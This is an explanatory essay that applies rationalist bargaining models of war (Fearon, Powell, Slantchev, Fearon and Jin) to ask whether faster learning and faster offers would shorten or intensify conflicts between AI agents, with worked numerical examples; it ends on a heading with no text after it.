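# Whether faster learning makes conflicts between AI agents shorter or more intense

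## What does it mean to learn during a conflict, and which speeds matter?

Bargaining theories of war try to explain why states, rebel groups and other armed parties fight over things they could have divided by agreement, and why they stop. Political scientists have developed these theories since the mid-1990s, and *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes them as the way the field now understands war. In one family of these theories, fighting is partly a way to learn. The two sides start with different beliefs about who would win or who could bear the losses, revise those beliefs as they fight, and settle once they agree closely enough. AI agents, meaning software systems that choose and carry out actions towards a goal with little human direction, might revise their beliefs in seconds. Their conflicts could still last longer than that, because revising beliefs is only one of several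 things that take time in a war.

A conflict between AI agents here means a dispute in which two or more such systems, acting for states, for firms or for themselves, can impose losses on each other. One example is two states' cyber systems attacking each other's networks. A milder one is two purchasing agents holding up a delivery while they haggle over a contract, which is close to the setting that *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) examines. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda on preventing destructive conflict between advanced AI systems, also counts human actors who rely on narrow but powerful AI tools. Almost all of the theory below was written about states and rebels, and sometimes unions and firms, rather than about machines.

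### Why fighting is a puzzle

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 1, such as a territory, a market or a block of computing capacity. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and each side loses 0.1, win or lose. A can then expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any agreement that gives A more than 0.5 and less than 0.7 is therefore better for both than fighting. If A gets 0.6, each side is 0.1 better off than it could expect to be from fighting.

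Fearon (1995) stated this in general form in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. If A wins with probability p, and the two sides' costs of fighting are cA and cB, then any division that gives A a share of the disputed good between p − cA and p + cB is better for both sides than fighting. This interval is called the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. Each side's cost is measured relative to how much it values the prize, so a side that cares little about the prize has a high cost even if it expects little damage.

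The result needs three fairly weak assumptions. There must be a true probability of victory, even if neither side knows it. Neither side may enjoy gambling with the prize for its own sake. The prize must also be divisible, with side payments if necessary. Under these assumptions, a war leaves both sides worse off than the same outcome reached by agreement. An explanation of a war therefore has to show what kept the two sides from a deal, not just that each expected to gain from fighting. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, compares this puzzle to an older one in economics about strikes, in which a firm and its workers destroy income they could have shared.

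### Fearon's two explanations

Fearon's first explanation is private information: one side knows something about its own strength, costs or aims that the other doesn't, and has a motive to misrepresent it. In his example, two sides can divide $100 or fight over it at a cost of $20 each. If the odds are even, fighting is worth $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each at least $31. If each side is certain it will win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

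Fearon, following the game theorist John Harsanyi, holds that rational agents with the same information reach the same estimate. The different estimates that make both sides so confident must therefore come from different information or from limits on how well people can analyse a complicated situation. Fearon sets the second source aside as a matter of bounded rationality. The distinction matters for AI agents because better and faster reasoning directly reduces the second source. It does much less about the first, since even an agent that reasons perfectly cannot infer a fact it has seen no trace of.

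Fighting can start without any disagreement about strength if A does not know which type of opponent it faces. A type is one of the possible versions of an opponent that a side cannot yet tell apart. In a second example with the numbers above, B is either weak, and A would win a war with probability 0.8, or strong, and A would win with probability 0.4. A thinks the two are equally likely, so its average chance of winning is 0.6. A can make one final demand. A weak B would concede up to 0.9 of the prize, and a strong B only 0.5. If A demands 0.9, a weak B gives in and a strong B fights, which leaves A with an expected 0.3. A's overall expected result is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. If A demands 0.5, both types accept and A gets 0.5. A therefore demands 0.9 and accepts an even chance of war, although a peaceful division was possible with either type. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced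 AI* (2025) describes the same trade-off for AI agents, in which a larger demand brings more if the other side accepts it but is more likely to be refused.

B could try to prevent this by announcing its type, but Fearon shows why an announcement alone would achieve nothing. If A demanded less after hearing "strong", a weak B would also say "strong", and A, expecting this, would learn nothing. His historical example is the Russo-Japanese War, which began in 1904. Russian leaders thought victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a 50% chance if it attacked at once, so the two estimates added up to more than 100%. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe a Japanese boast, and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it. A side can make its claims believable by doing something costly that a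 weaker side would hesitate to copy, such as mobilising troops, but such steps also risk starting the war.

The second explanation is a commitment problem, in which two sides fail to settle because one cannot credibly promise to keep the deal later, even if both know all the facts. A side that is about to grow stronger may sincerely offer generous terms today but have good reason to demand more next year, so its rival may prefer to fight before the balance shifts. Learning would not help them settle, because neither side is missing any information.

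Fearon also allows that conflict can arise over a prize that can't be divided, though he finds this explanation less convincing. Powell (2006) argues that such cases are really commitment problems. In Clifton's example, two countries that want the same indivisible territory could let a war simulator they both trust draw the winner instead of fighting, as long as the loser then hands the territory over.

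### Learning as a change in odds

For a rational agent, learning means Bayesian updating, and the rule is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if B is weak ÷ probability of the evidence if B is strong)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Evidence that is equally probable under both types has a ratio of 1, so no amount of it changes the odds.

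Suppose that in the second worked example, A and B first fight a small skirmish that does little damage, before A makes its demand. A wins the skirmish with probability 0.8 against a weak B and 0.4 against a strong one. If A loses, which has probability 0.2 against a weak B and 0.6 against a strong one, the likelihood ratio is one third, and the odds that B is weak fall from 1:1 to 1:3. The greedy demand is then worth only 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45 to A, less than the safe 0.5, so A asks for 0.5 and there is no war. If A wins, the odds rise to 2:1 and A still demands 0.9.

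Against a strong B, then, a single clash reduces the chance of war from 100 to 40 per cent. In the wars that still happen, A has won the skirmish by luck and drawn a reasonable but wrong conclusion. A faster processor would not prevent them, because an agent that takes a microsecond to move from odds of 1:1 to 2:1 holds the same mistaken belief as a general staff that takes a month. Only further evidence can correct it.

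### War as a lottery and war as a process

Fearon's 1995 model is a costly-lottery model, which means that choosing to fight ends the bargaining, both sides incur their costs, and chance picks a winner. Such models suit the question of why wars start, but they leave little room for learning. When a strong B refuses the demand of 0.9, A discovers its mistake too late to act on it. There is also little haggling before the war. Leventoglu and Tarar (2008) observe that in virtually all the models of this kind that they review, either the other side accepts the first offer or war follows.

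In a costly-process model, offers continue while the sides fight in rounds, and each round carries some risk of collapse, meaning the final defeat of one side. This collapse risk is written k per battle or λ per year. Powell (2004), in *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting*, built such a model for states uncertain about either the cost of fighting or the distribution of power. Fearon and Jin (2021), in *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, model a government against a rebel group and note that the parties could equally be two states, or a union and a firm. A refusal in these models is useful to the side that hears it, because that side can make a better offer after the next battle. The models can explain how long a war lasts, so we can ask how that length changes when the participants learn faster. Both families of models assume rational parties. Lake and Wan name doubts about that assumption as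 the main challenge to the theory of war between states, and Clifton warns that trained AI systems may run on a jumble of heuristics that no neat set of preferences would describe.

### Four speeds

"Faster learning" can refer to several different things in a costly-process model.

**Inference speed** is how quickly an agent turns evidence it already has into a new belief. AI raises it, because software can read ten thousand damage reports in the time an officer needs to read one.

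**Evidence rate** is how quickly fighting or other events produce new evidence. The rate may be very high in software, where attacks can follow one another quickly, but a convoy still needs days to reach the front. Some of the most important facts may also become harder to observe. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that satellites can show an adversary's equipment and give an idea of its data-centre capacity, but the algorithms running there are much harder to make out from afar. *AI prediction services and risks of war* argues that better forecasting doesn't necessarily reduce private information, because states that want better deals have a reason to defeat the other side's predictions, and military strength is easy to misrepresent. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, also expects the difficulty of measuring AI capabilities to cause information failures,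 though he is writing about conflict between AI and humanity, not between AIs.

**Offer rate** is how many proposals the sides can make and answer in a given time. Machines could exchange thousands a second, but slow communication was seldom the obstacle to agreement in human wars. Fearon notes in *Fighting Rather than Bargaining* that months or years can pass in interstate and civil wars without either side making a serious offer, meaning one with some chance of acceptance. If leaders hold back offers on purpose, faster communication won't lead them to make more. An agent that acts for a government may also have to wait for the government's consent to any terms of value.

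The last is the **speed of destruction**, how quickly the fighting uses up each side's resources and brings one of them towards collapse. AI should raise this speed most where human decisions were the slowest step, as they may be in network attacks or short-range defence. The effect should be smaller where the pace depends on how far a missile has to fly or how many a factory can build.

### Two expectations

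On one view, AI agents would fight very little because they would draw the full lesson from the first informative clash, exchange revised offers at once and settle, as A does after losing the skirmish. This view has some support in economic theory from the Coase conjecture, the result that bargaining under private information ends almost immediately when offers can follow each other very fast. It depends on the assumptions that the first clash is informative, that both sides can still negotiate afterwards, and that the quarrel was about information to begin with.

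The opposite view is that very fast fighting leaves no time to learn. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre described a possible future where combat moves too fast for humans to respond, and asked how anyone would end a war at that speed. Marwala (2026), in *The Politics of Speed*, fears that control over war and peace could pass from elected officials to autonomous systems. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law draws a parallel with the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading worsened a sudden collapse in American share prices. These warnings are mostly about people losing control, and an agent too fast for its operators might still have time to learn from its opponent and make an offer. The warnings bear on learning only if destruction happens faster than the agents themselves can gather evidence or settle.

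A last worked example shows how much the relative speeds of fighting, interpretation and diplomacy matter. Suppose that in a war the fighting takes 10 days to produce a useful piece of evidence, staffs take 5 days to interpret it, and diplomats take 15 days to make an offer and get an answer. The fighting continues throughout and destroys 0.1 per cent of the prize each day.

| What becomes faster | Length of one round | Loss per round |
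|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 days | 3% |
| Inference becomes instant | 25 days | 2.5% |
| Inference and offers become instant | 10 days | 1% |
| As above, and destruction is ten times faster | 10 days | 10% |
| As above, and evidence also arrives ten times faster | 1 day | 1% |

Instant inference alone shortens the war from 30 days to 25. In the last two rows, the war is shorter than the original and, measured by loss per day, ten times as intense. Total loss rises to more than three times the original with the slow evidence, but falls to a third of the original with the fast evidence.

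## How does fighting reveal information, and when does that end it?

In the last worked example, every ten days of fighting produced one useful piece of evidence. Costly-process models describe where such evidence comes from and how much two sides need before they settle. Political scientists developed the models below to study states at war. In most of them, a side learns from battles and from how its opponent responds to offers.

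### Wagner's objection to the lottery

Wagner (2000), in *Bargaining and War*, observes that nearly all wars end because the states agree to stop, even though they could go on fighting. A theory of war therefore has to explain why they needed to fight before they could agree. Wagner argues that fighting is part of bargaining, and that most theories treat it as an alternative to bargaining because they explain war entirely by a choice states make before it starts.

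Calling war a costly lottery can mean two things, according to passages of Wagner's article quoted in Wikisum's student notes, *Wagner*. Taken literally, it means that one refused offer leads to a fight to the finish, which few historical wars resemble. Taken loosely, it summarizes each state's prewar expectations about the eventual settlement and its cost. The loose reading could fit any war, but it doesn't explain where those expectations come from, which is what we wanted to know.

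Wagner's alternative uses a distinction that Clausewitz, the Prussian military theorist, drew between "absolute" war, which aims to disarm the enemy completely, and "real" war, the limited kind that states usually fight. Absolute war remains a threat during limited fighting, so each side compares any offer with what it could expect from fighting to the finish. That depends on its chance of winning, how soon the loser would be disarmed and the losses it would suffer in each period of fighting. The sides fight because their estimates of these things differ, and limited fighting tests those estimates against each other.

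Slantchev (2002), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium in a Stochastic Bargaining Model*, credits Wagner with the first model of wartime bargaining in which the sides take turns making offers and each round carries a risk of breakdown, though he says Wagner did not analyse it. Others had solved several models of this kind by 2004.

### Three ways to model a war

Darren Filson and Suzanne Werner published their model in 2002, Slantchev his main one in 2003, and Powell his in 2004. In each model, one side (A below) lacks information that the other (B) has. The models differ in what a battle does and in who may propose terms.

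| | Filson and Werner | Slantchev | Powell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a battle | Uses up resources; a side that falls below a threshold loses the war | Moves one side a step closer to total victory | May cause either side to collapse |
| Who makes offers | Only A | A and B in turn | Only A |
| What A does not know | Its chance of winning a battle | Its chance of winning a battle | B's cost of fighting, or the distribution of power |

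Filson and Werner's battles are the most realistic of the three, since armies do run out of men and equipment. But the model is hard to solve, and they worked out a case in which resources are so scarce that the war can last only two battles. In their model, a war can start because the attacker underestimates the defender, who then fights to show that it needn't concede so much. *The Dynamics of Bargaining and War* (Filson and Werner 2007) describes their earlier work as dealing with simple environments and says that a theory of rising and declining powers would need more elements.

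*The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev, 2003) gives the fullest account of bargaining. Two states, A and B, want to divide a flow of benefits, and a row of military objectives separates total defeat from total victory. A proposes a division. If B refuses, they fight one battle over one objective, and then B proposes. Each battle harms both sides, and a side that loses every objective loses all the benefits.

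If both sides know A's chance of winning a battle, they settle on the first offer and never fight. Slantchev finds that a side that has just won a battle asks for more, but the wish to end a damaging war always outweighs the larger demand. This rules out a common explanation for long wars, that the winner's demands make a deal impossible. Luck on the battlefield can't keep a war going unless A is also unsure how strong B is.

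Powell's model is simpler. A makes one offer, and B accepts or refuses. If B refuses, they can fight a battle, in which each side has a risk of collapse that stays constant throughout the war. If both survive, A makes another offer. Powell also examined what happens when A can make many offers between battles, which matters a good deal for fast agents.

### Why a refusal is believable

In all three models, A screens B by making a series of rising offers, which weaker types accept earlier than stronger ones. The first offer is low, and a weak B accepts because its prospects in the war are poor. If B refuses, A concludes that B is probably strong and improves the offer.

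A weak B could copy a strong B by refusing A's early offer and waiting for better terms. But it would first have to fight another battle, suffering further losses, and it would be more likely to lose than a strong B. A sets its early offer so that a weak B does slightly better by accepting it than by waiting. Fighting makes a refusal believable because B has to go through a battle to show that it is strong. In Fearon's example, a weak B could claim to be strong without giving anything up, so A learned nothing from the claim.

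Under screening, a weak B gets better terms than it would if A knew the truth, because A has to allow for the possibility that B is strong. A strong B has to fight for terms that a fully informed A would have given it at once. Slantchev infers that powerful states will try to reveal their strength and that weaker ones will oppose such openness. He also concludes that a weak state can sensibly start a war it would lose in the long run, because it can fight briefly and then settle with an opponent who overestimates it.

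### Learning from battles alone

Battle results are useful evidence because B can't fake them for long. A weak B can bluff in negotiations, but it will keep losing battles more often than a strong B would. Luck also affects battles, so each result is only weak evidence.

Battles can be slow to reveal an opponent's strength. Suppose that A makes no offers and learns only from whether B survives each battle. A strong B collapses with probability 0.05 per battle and a weak B with probability 0.20. For simplicity, A never collapses. A begins with odds of 1:3 that B is strong. Each battle that B survives multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19.

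The odds must grow ninefold to move from 1:3 to 3:1. Twelve battles multiply them by 7.9 and thirteen by 9.3, so A needs thirteen. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of confidence.

| Odds that B is strong | Battles needed | Chance that a weak B survives them | Chance that a strong B survives them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 7 | 21% | 70% |
| 3:1 | 13 | 5% | 51% |
| 9:1 | 20 | 1% | 36% |

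A faster computer does not reduce the thirteen battles A needs, because A is limited by how quickly evidence arrives, not by how quickly it can analyze that evidence. If the armies fight one battle a week, A needs three months, whether its analysts are officers or machines.

A more perceptive agent might still do better than a faster one, because it could get more evidence out of each battle. In the example, A sees only whether B has collapsed, but a real battle leaves other traces, such as how much ammunition B used or how quickly it replaced its losses. If A could learn enough from these to double its odds that B is strong after each battle in which a strong B held out, it would need four battles instead of thirteen. This gain depends on the battles leaving traces that A can find.

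If A's initial odds are right, most of these wars would end in B's total defeat. A thinks at the start that B is probably weak, and a weak B rarely lasts thirteen battles. In about 83 wars out of 100, B would collapse before A reaches 3:1 odds that B is strong.

### Learning from offers as well

Wagner stressed what battles can teach, and thought this evidence in some ways better than anything a side could infer from its opponent's bargaining. Powell's analysis corrects the emphasis. When A is unsure about the distribution of power, it learns from battles in addition to learning from refusals, and one does not replace the other. In terms of odds:

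new odds that B is strong = old odds × ratio from the refusal × ratio from the battle

Both are likelihood ratios, now with the strong type's probability in the numerator. Suppose a strong B always refuses A's offers and a weak B refuses half of them. Each refusal then doubles the odds that B is strong, and each battle B survives multiplies them by a further 1.19. A reaches 3:1 after three rounds, instead of the thirteen it would need from battles alone. If a weak B would accept the offer eight times out of nine, a single refusal multiplies the odds by nine, which is enough to reach 3:1.

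If A is unsure only about how much B minds losses, the two types of B fight equally well. The likelihood ratio from each battle is then 1, so A would learn nothing from the fighting, however many battles there were and however perfectly A observed them. A can still learn from B's refusals, because a B that minds losses more is less willing to fight another battle.

In Powell's model, A can only grow more pessimistic as the war goes on, since refusals and survival both suggest a strong B. Slantchev allows the evidence to conflict. B may refuse an offer, which suggests strength, and then lose the battle, which suggests weakness, and A has to combine the two. Lucky early wins against a strong B can therefore mislead A into lowering its demands too slowly, which prolongs the war. Early defeats would bring A to reasonable terms sooner.

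### How much more an offer can reveal

Slantchev's main finding about learning is that bargaining behaviour can reveal more than battles do. The clearest example is in Slantchev's (2006) correction to *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, where A wins each battle with probability 0.75 if B is moderately strong and 0.15 if B is very strong. A initially thinks there is a 10% chance that B is very strong. That estimate rises to 27% if A loses a battle and falls to 2% if A wins. But if B refuses an offer that only a moderately strong opponent would accept, the estimate rises to 100%.

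A risks a refusal for the same reason as in the earlier example of the greedy demand, though the stakes are smaller. Suppose A holds six of the ten objectives. An offer that both types would accept lets A keep 0.32 of the benefits. An offer that only the moderate type would accept lets A keep 0.35 if it is accepted, and is worth 0.34 on average. A therefore accepts a one-in-ten chance of a battle to gain an average of 0.02.

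The correction matters because the original 2003 article got part of the bargaining wrong. In that version, A also thought that B might be weak, and the bargaining had three steps. A weak B accepted A's first offer. After a battle, a moderate B made a reasonable counteroffer, while a very strong B demanded something absurd to show that it was willing to fight on. After one more battle, A gave the very strong B what it wanted. The article got A's reaction to the reasonable counteroffer wrong. A should realise that only a moderate B would make it, and so hold out for a larger share.

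A patient B of the moderate type can anticipate this and would rather make an absurd demand too. In the numerical example, with A holding six objectives, hiding its type this way is worth 0.56 to B, compared with 0.26 for a counteroffer that reveals it. A then learns nothing from B's own proposals, but it still learns from the battle that follows and from B's answer to A's next offer. In his errata, Slantchev writes that the original equilibrium needs more restrictive conditions than he had claimed, but he maintains that the substance of the article stands. That seems right for the comparison between refusals and battles, but the case is weaker for counteroffers, because patient opponents can make theirs uninformative.

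### When fighting stops

According to Slantchev's principle of convergence, fighting stops being useful when it no longer changes what the sides believe, and at that point they settle. They only have to agree closely enough on how likely each outcome is, so two states can make peace while either could still win.

They don't have to remove all doubt either. In the numerical example above, with A holding six objectives, A stops screening once it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that B is very strong. A still thinks B is probably the moderate type, but from then on the possible gain from a tougher offer is too small to justify the risk of a battle, so A offers terms that either type will accept.

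The number of battles this takes depends on how much the types differ. If a strong B is only slightly stronger than a weak one, A gains little by telling them apart and settles at once or soon after. If the types are very different, A would lose a lot by confusing them, so it will fight longer to avoid that mistake. Very great uncertainty can last until one side collapses. Slantchev considers such a total defeat a rare accident of the same learning process and suggests the Second World War as an example. Total defeat was common in the thirteen-battle example because A made no offers there.

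Patience lengthens these wars. A patient side cares more about the terms it will live under for years than about the damage from one more battle, so it holds out. Slantchev was thinking of governments, some of which expect to stay in power longer than others. But patience in the model means how little a side minds waiting one more round, so it also depends on how long a round lasts. If a round takes a second instead of a month, and does correspondingly less damage, even an impatient agent loses almost nothing by waiting for the next one. Two such agents might fight more battles than two armies would and still finish much sooner.

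### When the sides stop making offers

The fast learning in these models depends heavily on a steady exchange of offers. Slantchev requires each side to make a counteroffer whenever it refuses an offer, and he acknowledges that this rule speeds up the flow of information. Governments don't have to make counteroffers, and he suggests that they often avoid talks until an armistice because talks reveal so much. Min criticises research that treats wartime negotiation as constant and mechanical in *Talking While Fighting*. He compiled daily records of negotiations in all interstate wars since 1816 and found that talks have been more frequent in wars since 1945.

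Fearon gives a reason why rational sides might stop making serious offers. If B accepts an offer, A learns that B would probably have accepted less. If A can then withdraw the offer and make a worse one, accepting is dangerous, and B may do better to refuse everything for a while. A then learns very little from refusals, because weak and strong opponents both refuse. The sides have to rely on what they learn from the battlefield, which in the worked example again takes thirteen battles, however fast the agents can think.

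## If agents could update and make offers instantly, would fighting disappear?

Suppose both sides make serious offers, draw every conclusion they can from the answers, and lose no time between offers. Fearon describes full rationality as a force for rapid settlement, because each side can work out the true odds of winning from how the other bargains. Economists have a similar result for buyers and sellers, the Coase conjecture. It carries over to war if the only thing in doubt is how much one side minds fighting, but if the doubt is about who would win, a war can still last for years.

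### The seller who cannot hold a price

In one example, a seller has an item that cost nothing to make, and the buyer would pay at most either 100 or 40 for it. The seller thinks the two are equally likely. If the seller had to set one price and never change it, they would ask 100, sell half the time and earn 50 on average. A price of 40 would always sell but earn only 40.

The buyer has no reason to believe that the price will never change. If the buyer refuses to pay 100, the seller concludes that the buyer probably has the lower value and should then ask 40 straight away. A buyer who would pay 100 foresees this cut and waits for it, so the price the seller can charge at first depends on how much that buyer loses by waiting. At a price of 40, this buyer gains 60. If waiting for the next offer removes 10 per cent of that gain, the buyer will pay up to 46 to avoid the wait. If it removes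 1 per cent, the buyer will pay up to 40.60, and at 0.1 per cent, up to 40.06. As offers speed up, the opening price falls towards 40 and the item sells almost at once.

Ronald Coase described the seller's problem in 1972, and Faruk Gul, Hugo Sonnenschein and Robert Wilson proved a version of the conjecture in 1986. Fearon and Jin apply it to war by treating a government as a buyer of peace and a rebel group as the seller. The government would like to raise its offers slowly, so that weak rebels settle for less than strong ones. But a refusal suggests that the rebels are strong, and the government then wants to end a damaging war by improving its offer immediately. Weak rebels know this and refuse as well. If the next offer comes a moment later, they lose almost nothing by refusing, so the government has to start close to the terms that strong rebels would accept.

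Very fast offers bring peace, but the government does worse. It can no longer use its offers to separate weak rebels from strong ones, so weak rebels get nearly the same terms as strong ones.

In *Long Wars*, Baliga and Sjöström (2023) explain that a government able to bind itself to a schedule of offers would make a low offer and then fight for a long time before making a better one. Weak rebels, who do badly in a long fight, would take the low offer, and strong rebels would have to fight through the delay. The Coase conjecture assumes that nobody can make such a commitment. That may matter for AI agents, because a program might be able to prove to its opponent that it will make no new offer before a certain date. Two agents that can exchange thousands of offers a second could then bargain as slowly as two governments, because one of them gains from the delay.

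### Many offers before each battle

Powell's 2004 model lets the sides exchange any number of offers before each battle. If the government is unsure only about the rebels' costs, then as the number of offers grows, bargaining resolves the uncertainty before the first battle and the sides settle without fighting, as the Coase conjecture predicts. If the government is unsure about the rebels' strength, there is some chance of at least one battle however many offers the sides exchange, unless the first offer already satisfies the toughest type of opponent.

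According to Fearon, as Baliga and Sjöström report, only a battle can separate weak rebels from strong ones in this second case, and the time between battles is fixed. Weak rebels can refuse many offers in quick succession as easily as strong ones can.

We can't infer from Powell's result how long a war would last if the battles also came faster, so Fearon and Jin let the time between battles shrink along with the time between offers.

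### Fearon and Jin's model

The rounds follow the same pattern as Powell's, with the government making every offer. The sides divide a yearly income, such as the revenue of a province, and an accepted division is permanent. Each side keeps some income while fighting, but the two amounts add up to less than the whole, so fighting is wasteful. An outright winner takes the whole income from then on. Only the rebels know whether they are weak or strong.

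The results depend on how strong rebels differ from weak ones. With independent values, both types are equally likely to win, but strong rebels suffer less from fighting. The government therefore knows what a war is worth to it, whichever type it faces. With interdependent values, the types differ in their military prospects, so a government that doesn't know how strong the rebels are can't know its own prospects either.

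Economists usually explain interdependent values with a used car. The seller knows whether the car is bad (a "lemon"), but the buyer finds out only after paying. War differs because fighting, which corresponds to not buying, can teach the government about the rebels. Fearon and Jin compare this to haggling over a car while driving it across the country.

One of their cases is an insurgency. The income is 1 a year, and during the fighting the government keeps 0.3, while the rebels keep 0.5 if they are strong and 0.1 if they are weak. The rebels can never overthrow the government. The government would defeat weak rebels after a year on average, but it could never defeat strong ones. Both sides discount the future at 5 per cent a year.

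A worked example with these figures, for very frequent offers, gives the following bargaining ranges:

| Type of rebels | Least they accept, per year | Most the government would give if it knew their type |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.005 | 0.033 |
| Strong | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The two ranges do not overlap. Suppose the government offers 0.2 and the rebels accept. Strong rebels would have refused, so the government learns that its opponent is weak and that it would have done better to keep fighting. Every accepted offer between 0.033 and 0.5 would cause this ex post regret.

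Concessions are slow because of regret. The government would do best to raise its offer to 0.033 and stay there until weak rebels accepted. But if weak rebels were sure to accept 0.033, a refusal would prove that the rebels were strong, and the government would go straight to 0.5. Weak rebels would then regret accepting 0.033, so they would refuse it to get 0.5. The government could also offer 0.5 at the start, but it prefers to fight while it believes that the rebels are probably weak.

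The government's remaining option is to raise the offer gradually through the whole zone of regret. It can tolerate this only if weak rebels rarely accept, since it loses from each acceptance. But if both types nearly always refuse, the likelihood ratio of a refusal is close to 1, so the government learns very little from it.

With independent values, by contrast, any deal that strong rebels would accept is also better for the government than fighting weak ones. The government therefore seeks a quick agreement, and the Coase conjecture holds.

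### How long the longest war can be

Fearon and Jin summarise the room for regret in a constant, A:

A = (π − w_w − x_w) ÷ (x_s − x_w)

Here π is the yearly income, w_w is what fighting weak rebels is worth to the government per year, and x_w and x_s are the least that weak and strong rebels will accept. The numerator is the width of the bargaining range with weak rebels, and the denominator is the difference between the two types' minimum terms. If A is 1 or more, the government never regrets a deal. In the insurgency case, A is only 0.058.

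From this they derive a length of time:

T = log(1/A) ÷ (ρ + λ_w)

The logarithm is natural, ρ is the discount rate, and λ_w is the collapse risk per year in a war between the government and weak rebels. T is the length of fighting at which weak rebels would do equally well by accepting the most the government would willingly give them, 0.033 in the insurgency case, or by fighting on in the hope of getting the strong rebels' terms later. The longer they would have to fight, the less attractive fighting on is, because the reward is further away and they may not survive to collect it. In the insurgency case, T is log(17.3) ÷ 1.05, or about 2.7 years.

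Neither the offer rate nor inference speed appears in the formula. Faster combat does affect T, by raising λ_w.

As the gap between offers shrinks to nothing, the longest possible war approaches one of these limits:

| Situation | Longest possible war |
|---|---|
| The government would regret no deal (A is at least 1) | Zero |
| Regret is possible, but the government thinks weak rebels sufficiently unlikely | Zero |
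| Regret is possible, weak rebels are likely enough, and both types survive fighting equally well | 2T |
| Regret is possible, weak rebels are likely enough, and weak rebels' wars end sooner | Above zero, at most T |

"Sufficiently unlikely" has an exact meaning. The Coase conjecture fails once the odds that the rebels are weak exceed this threshold:

threshold odds = (ρ + λ_s) ÷ (ρ + λ_w) × (gain from peace with strong rebels ÷ loss from giving weak rebels the same terms)

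λ_s is the collapse risk in a war against strong rebels. In the insurgency case, peace with strong rebels at 0.5 gains the government 0.2 a year, while giving weak rebels 0.5 loses it 0.467. The threshold is then odds of 1:49. Instant offers would prevent a prolonged war only if the government thought there was at most a 2 per cent chance that the rebels were weak.

The difference between T and 2T depends on whether the rebels' survival is evidence of their strength. If both types survive equally well, the government learns only from refusals. Weak rebels then either settle almost immediately or hold out until very near the end, and the offers take as long to reach the zone of regret as to pass through it. If weak rebels collapse sooner than strong ones, they have more trouble imitating them, and survival and refusals push the government's beliefs in the same direction. For the same T, the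 longest war is then at most half as long as in the first case. Fearon and Jin also find that a war is more likely to begin when fighting is informative, though they admit that the intuition for this is not completely clear.

### What faster offers change

Fearon and Jin calculated how wars would go at different offer rates. In the cases below, the government starts out 75 per cent sure that the rebels are weak. The offers come faster from case to case, but the yearly risk of collapse stays the same.

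| What the government is unsure about | Offers | Longest war | Average war | Chance of war | Wars ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs only | Monthly | 3 months | 0.16 years | 58% | 84% |
| Costs only | Daily | About 3 days | 0.01 years | 56% | 99% |
| Costs, and a slight difference in strength | Monthly | 0.75 years | 0.37 years | 78% | 65% |
| Costs, and a slight difference in strength | Daily | 0.55 years | 0.27 years | 81% | 73% |
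| Insurgency | Monthly | 2.92 years | 1.23 years | 77% | 73% |
| Insurgency | Weekly | 2.73 years | 1.02 years | 85% | 79% |

When only costs are uncertain, faster offers cut the longest war from three months to about three days. They hardly affect how often war begins, because the model counts any refusal of the first offer as a war. With daily offers, a refusal leads to a day or so of fighting instead of a month or more, and almost all of these short wars end in agreement.

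Even a very small doubt about strength changes this. In the second pair of rows, strong rebels would win 51 per cent of wars fought to the finish and weak rebels 49 per cent. This lowers A from 1.5 to about 0.75. The formula gives a T of 0.27 years, so 2T is 0.55 years, the same as the figure for daily offers. Exchanging offers every second would bring almost no further improvement.

In the insurgency case, moving from monthly to weekly offers shortens the longest war only from 2.92 to 2.73 years. With instant offers, it would last about 2.64 years, based on a worked example using Fearon and Jin's formula for the limit. The chance of war, however, rises from 0.77 to 0.85. When offers are more frequent, each one does less to separate weak rebels from strong ones, so fewer weak rebels accept the first. The expected amount of fighting per dispute, which is the chance of war multiplied by its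 average length, falls from 0.95 to 0.87 years, or about 8 per cent.

In another of their cases, strong rebels would win three wars in four and weak rebels one in four. The chance of war is only 26 per cent, because nearly all weak rebels take the first offer. The government learns a great deal from a refusal of that offer, but it keeps fighting. With monthly offers, a war can last more than five years, and 97 per cent of wars end in military victory.

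The threshold odds explain why. In a worked example of this case, peace with strong rebels gains the government about 0.01 a year, while paying weak rebels the same price loses it about 0.47, or 49 times as much. The government therefore wants to be 98 per cent sure that the rebels are strong before it pays. With very fast offers, it reaches that threshold in the opening moments of bargaining, and its beliefs then stay there for up to 5.4 years. Two AI agents in this position could learn almost everything about each other within a second and still fight until one collapsed.

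How much fast bargaining helps AI agents therefore depends on what they don't know. Two purchasing agents unsure of each other's deadlines are close to the case of uncertain costs and should settle quickly. Two cyber systems that don't know which could disable the other are closer to the case of uncertain strength.

The figures deserve some caution because *Armed Conflict Bargaining* is a 2021 draft whose model has only two types of rebels and lets only the government make offers. One of its limits is partly conjecture. When weak rebels collapse sooner, Fearon and Jin show that the longest war lasts at most T, but they have not proved their formula for its exact length. They leave out the case in which strong rebels end wars sooner than weak ones, which could well describe an attacker that either wins quickly or not at all. They also assume that the government honours any offer the rebels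 accept, and without that assumption the delays grow longer.

They do not consider the model detailed enough to calibrate, but the comparison with real wars favours uncertainty about strength over uncertainty about costs as an explanation of how long wars last. Since the Second World War, the median war between states has lasted 3.4 months and the median civil war eight years. With daily offers, uncertainty about costs would produce wars of a few days.

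### Could a better procedure avoid the delay?

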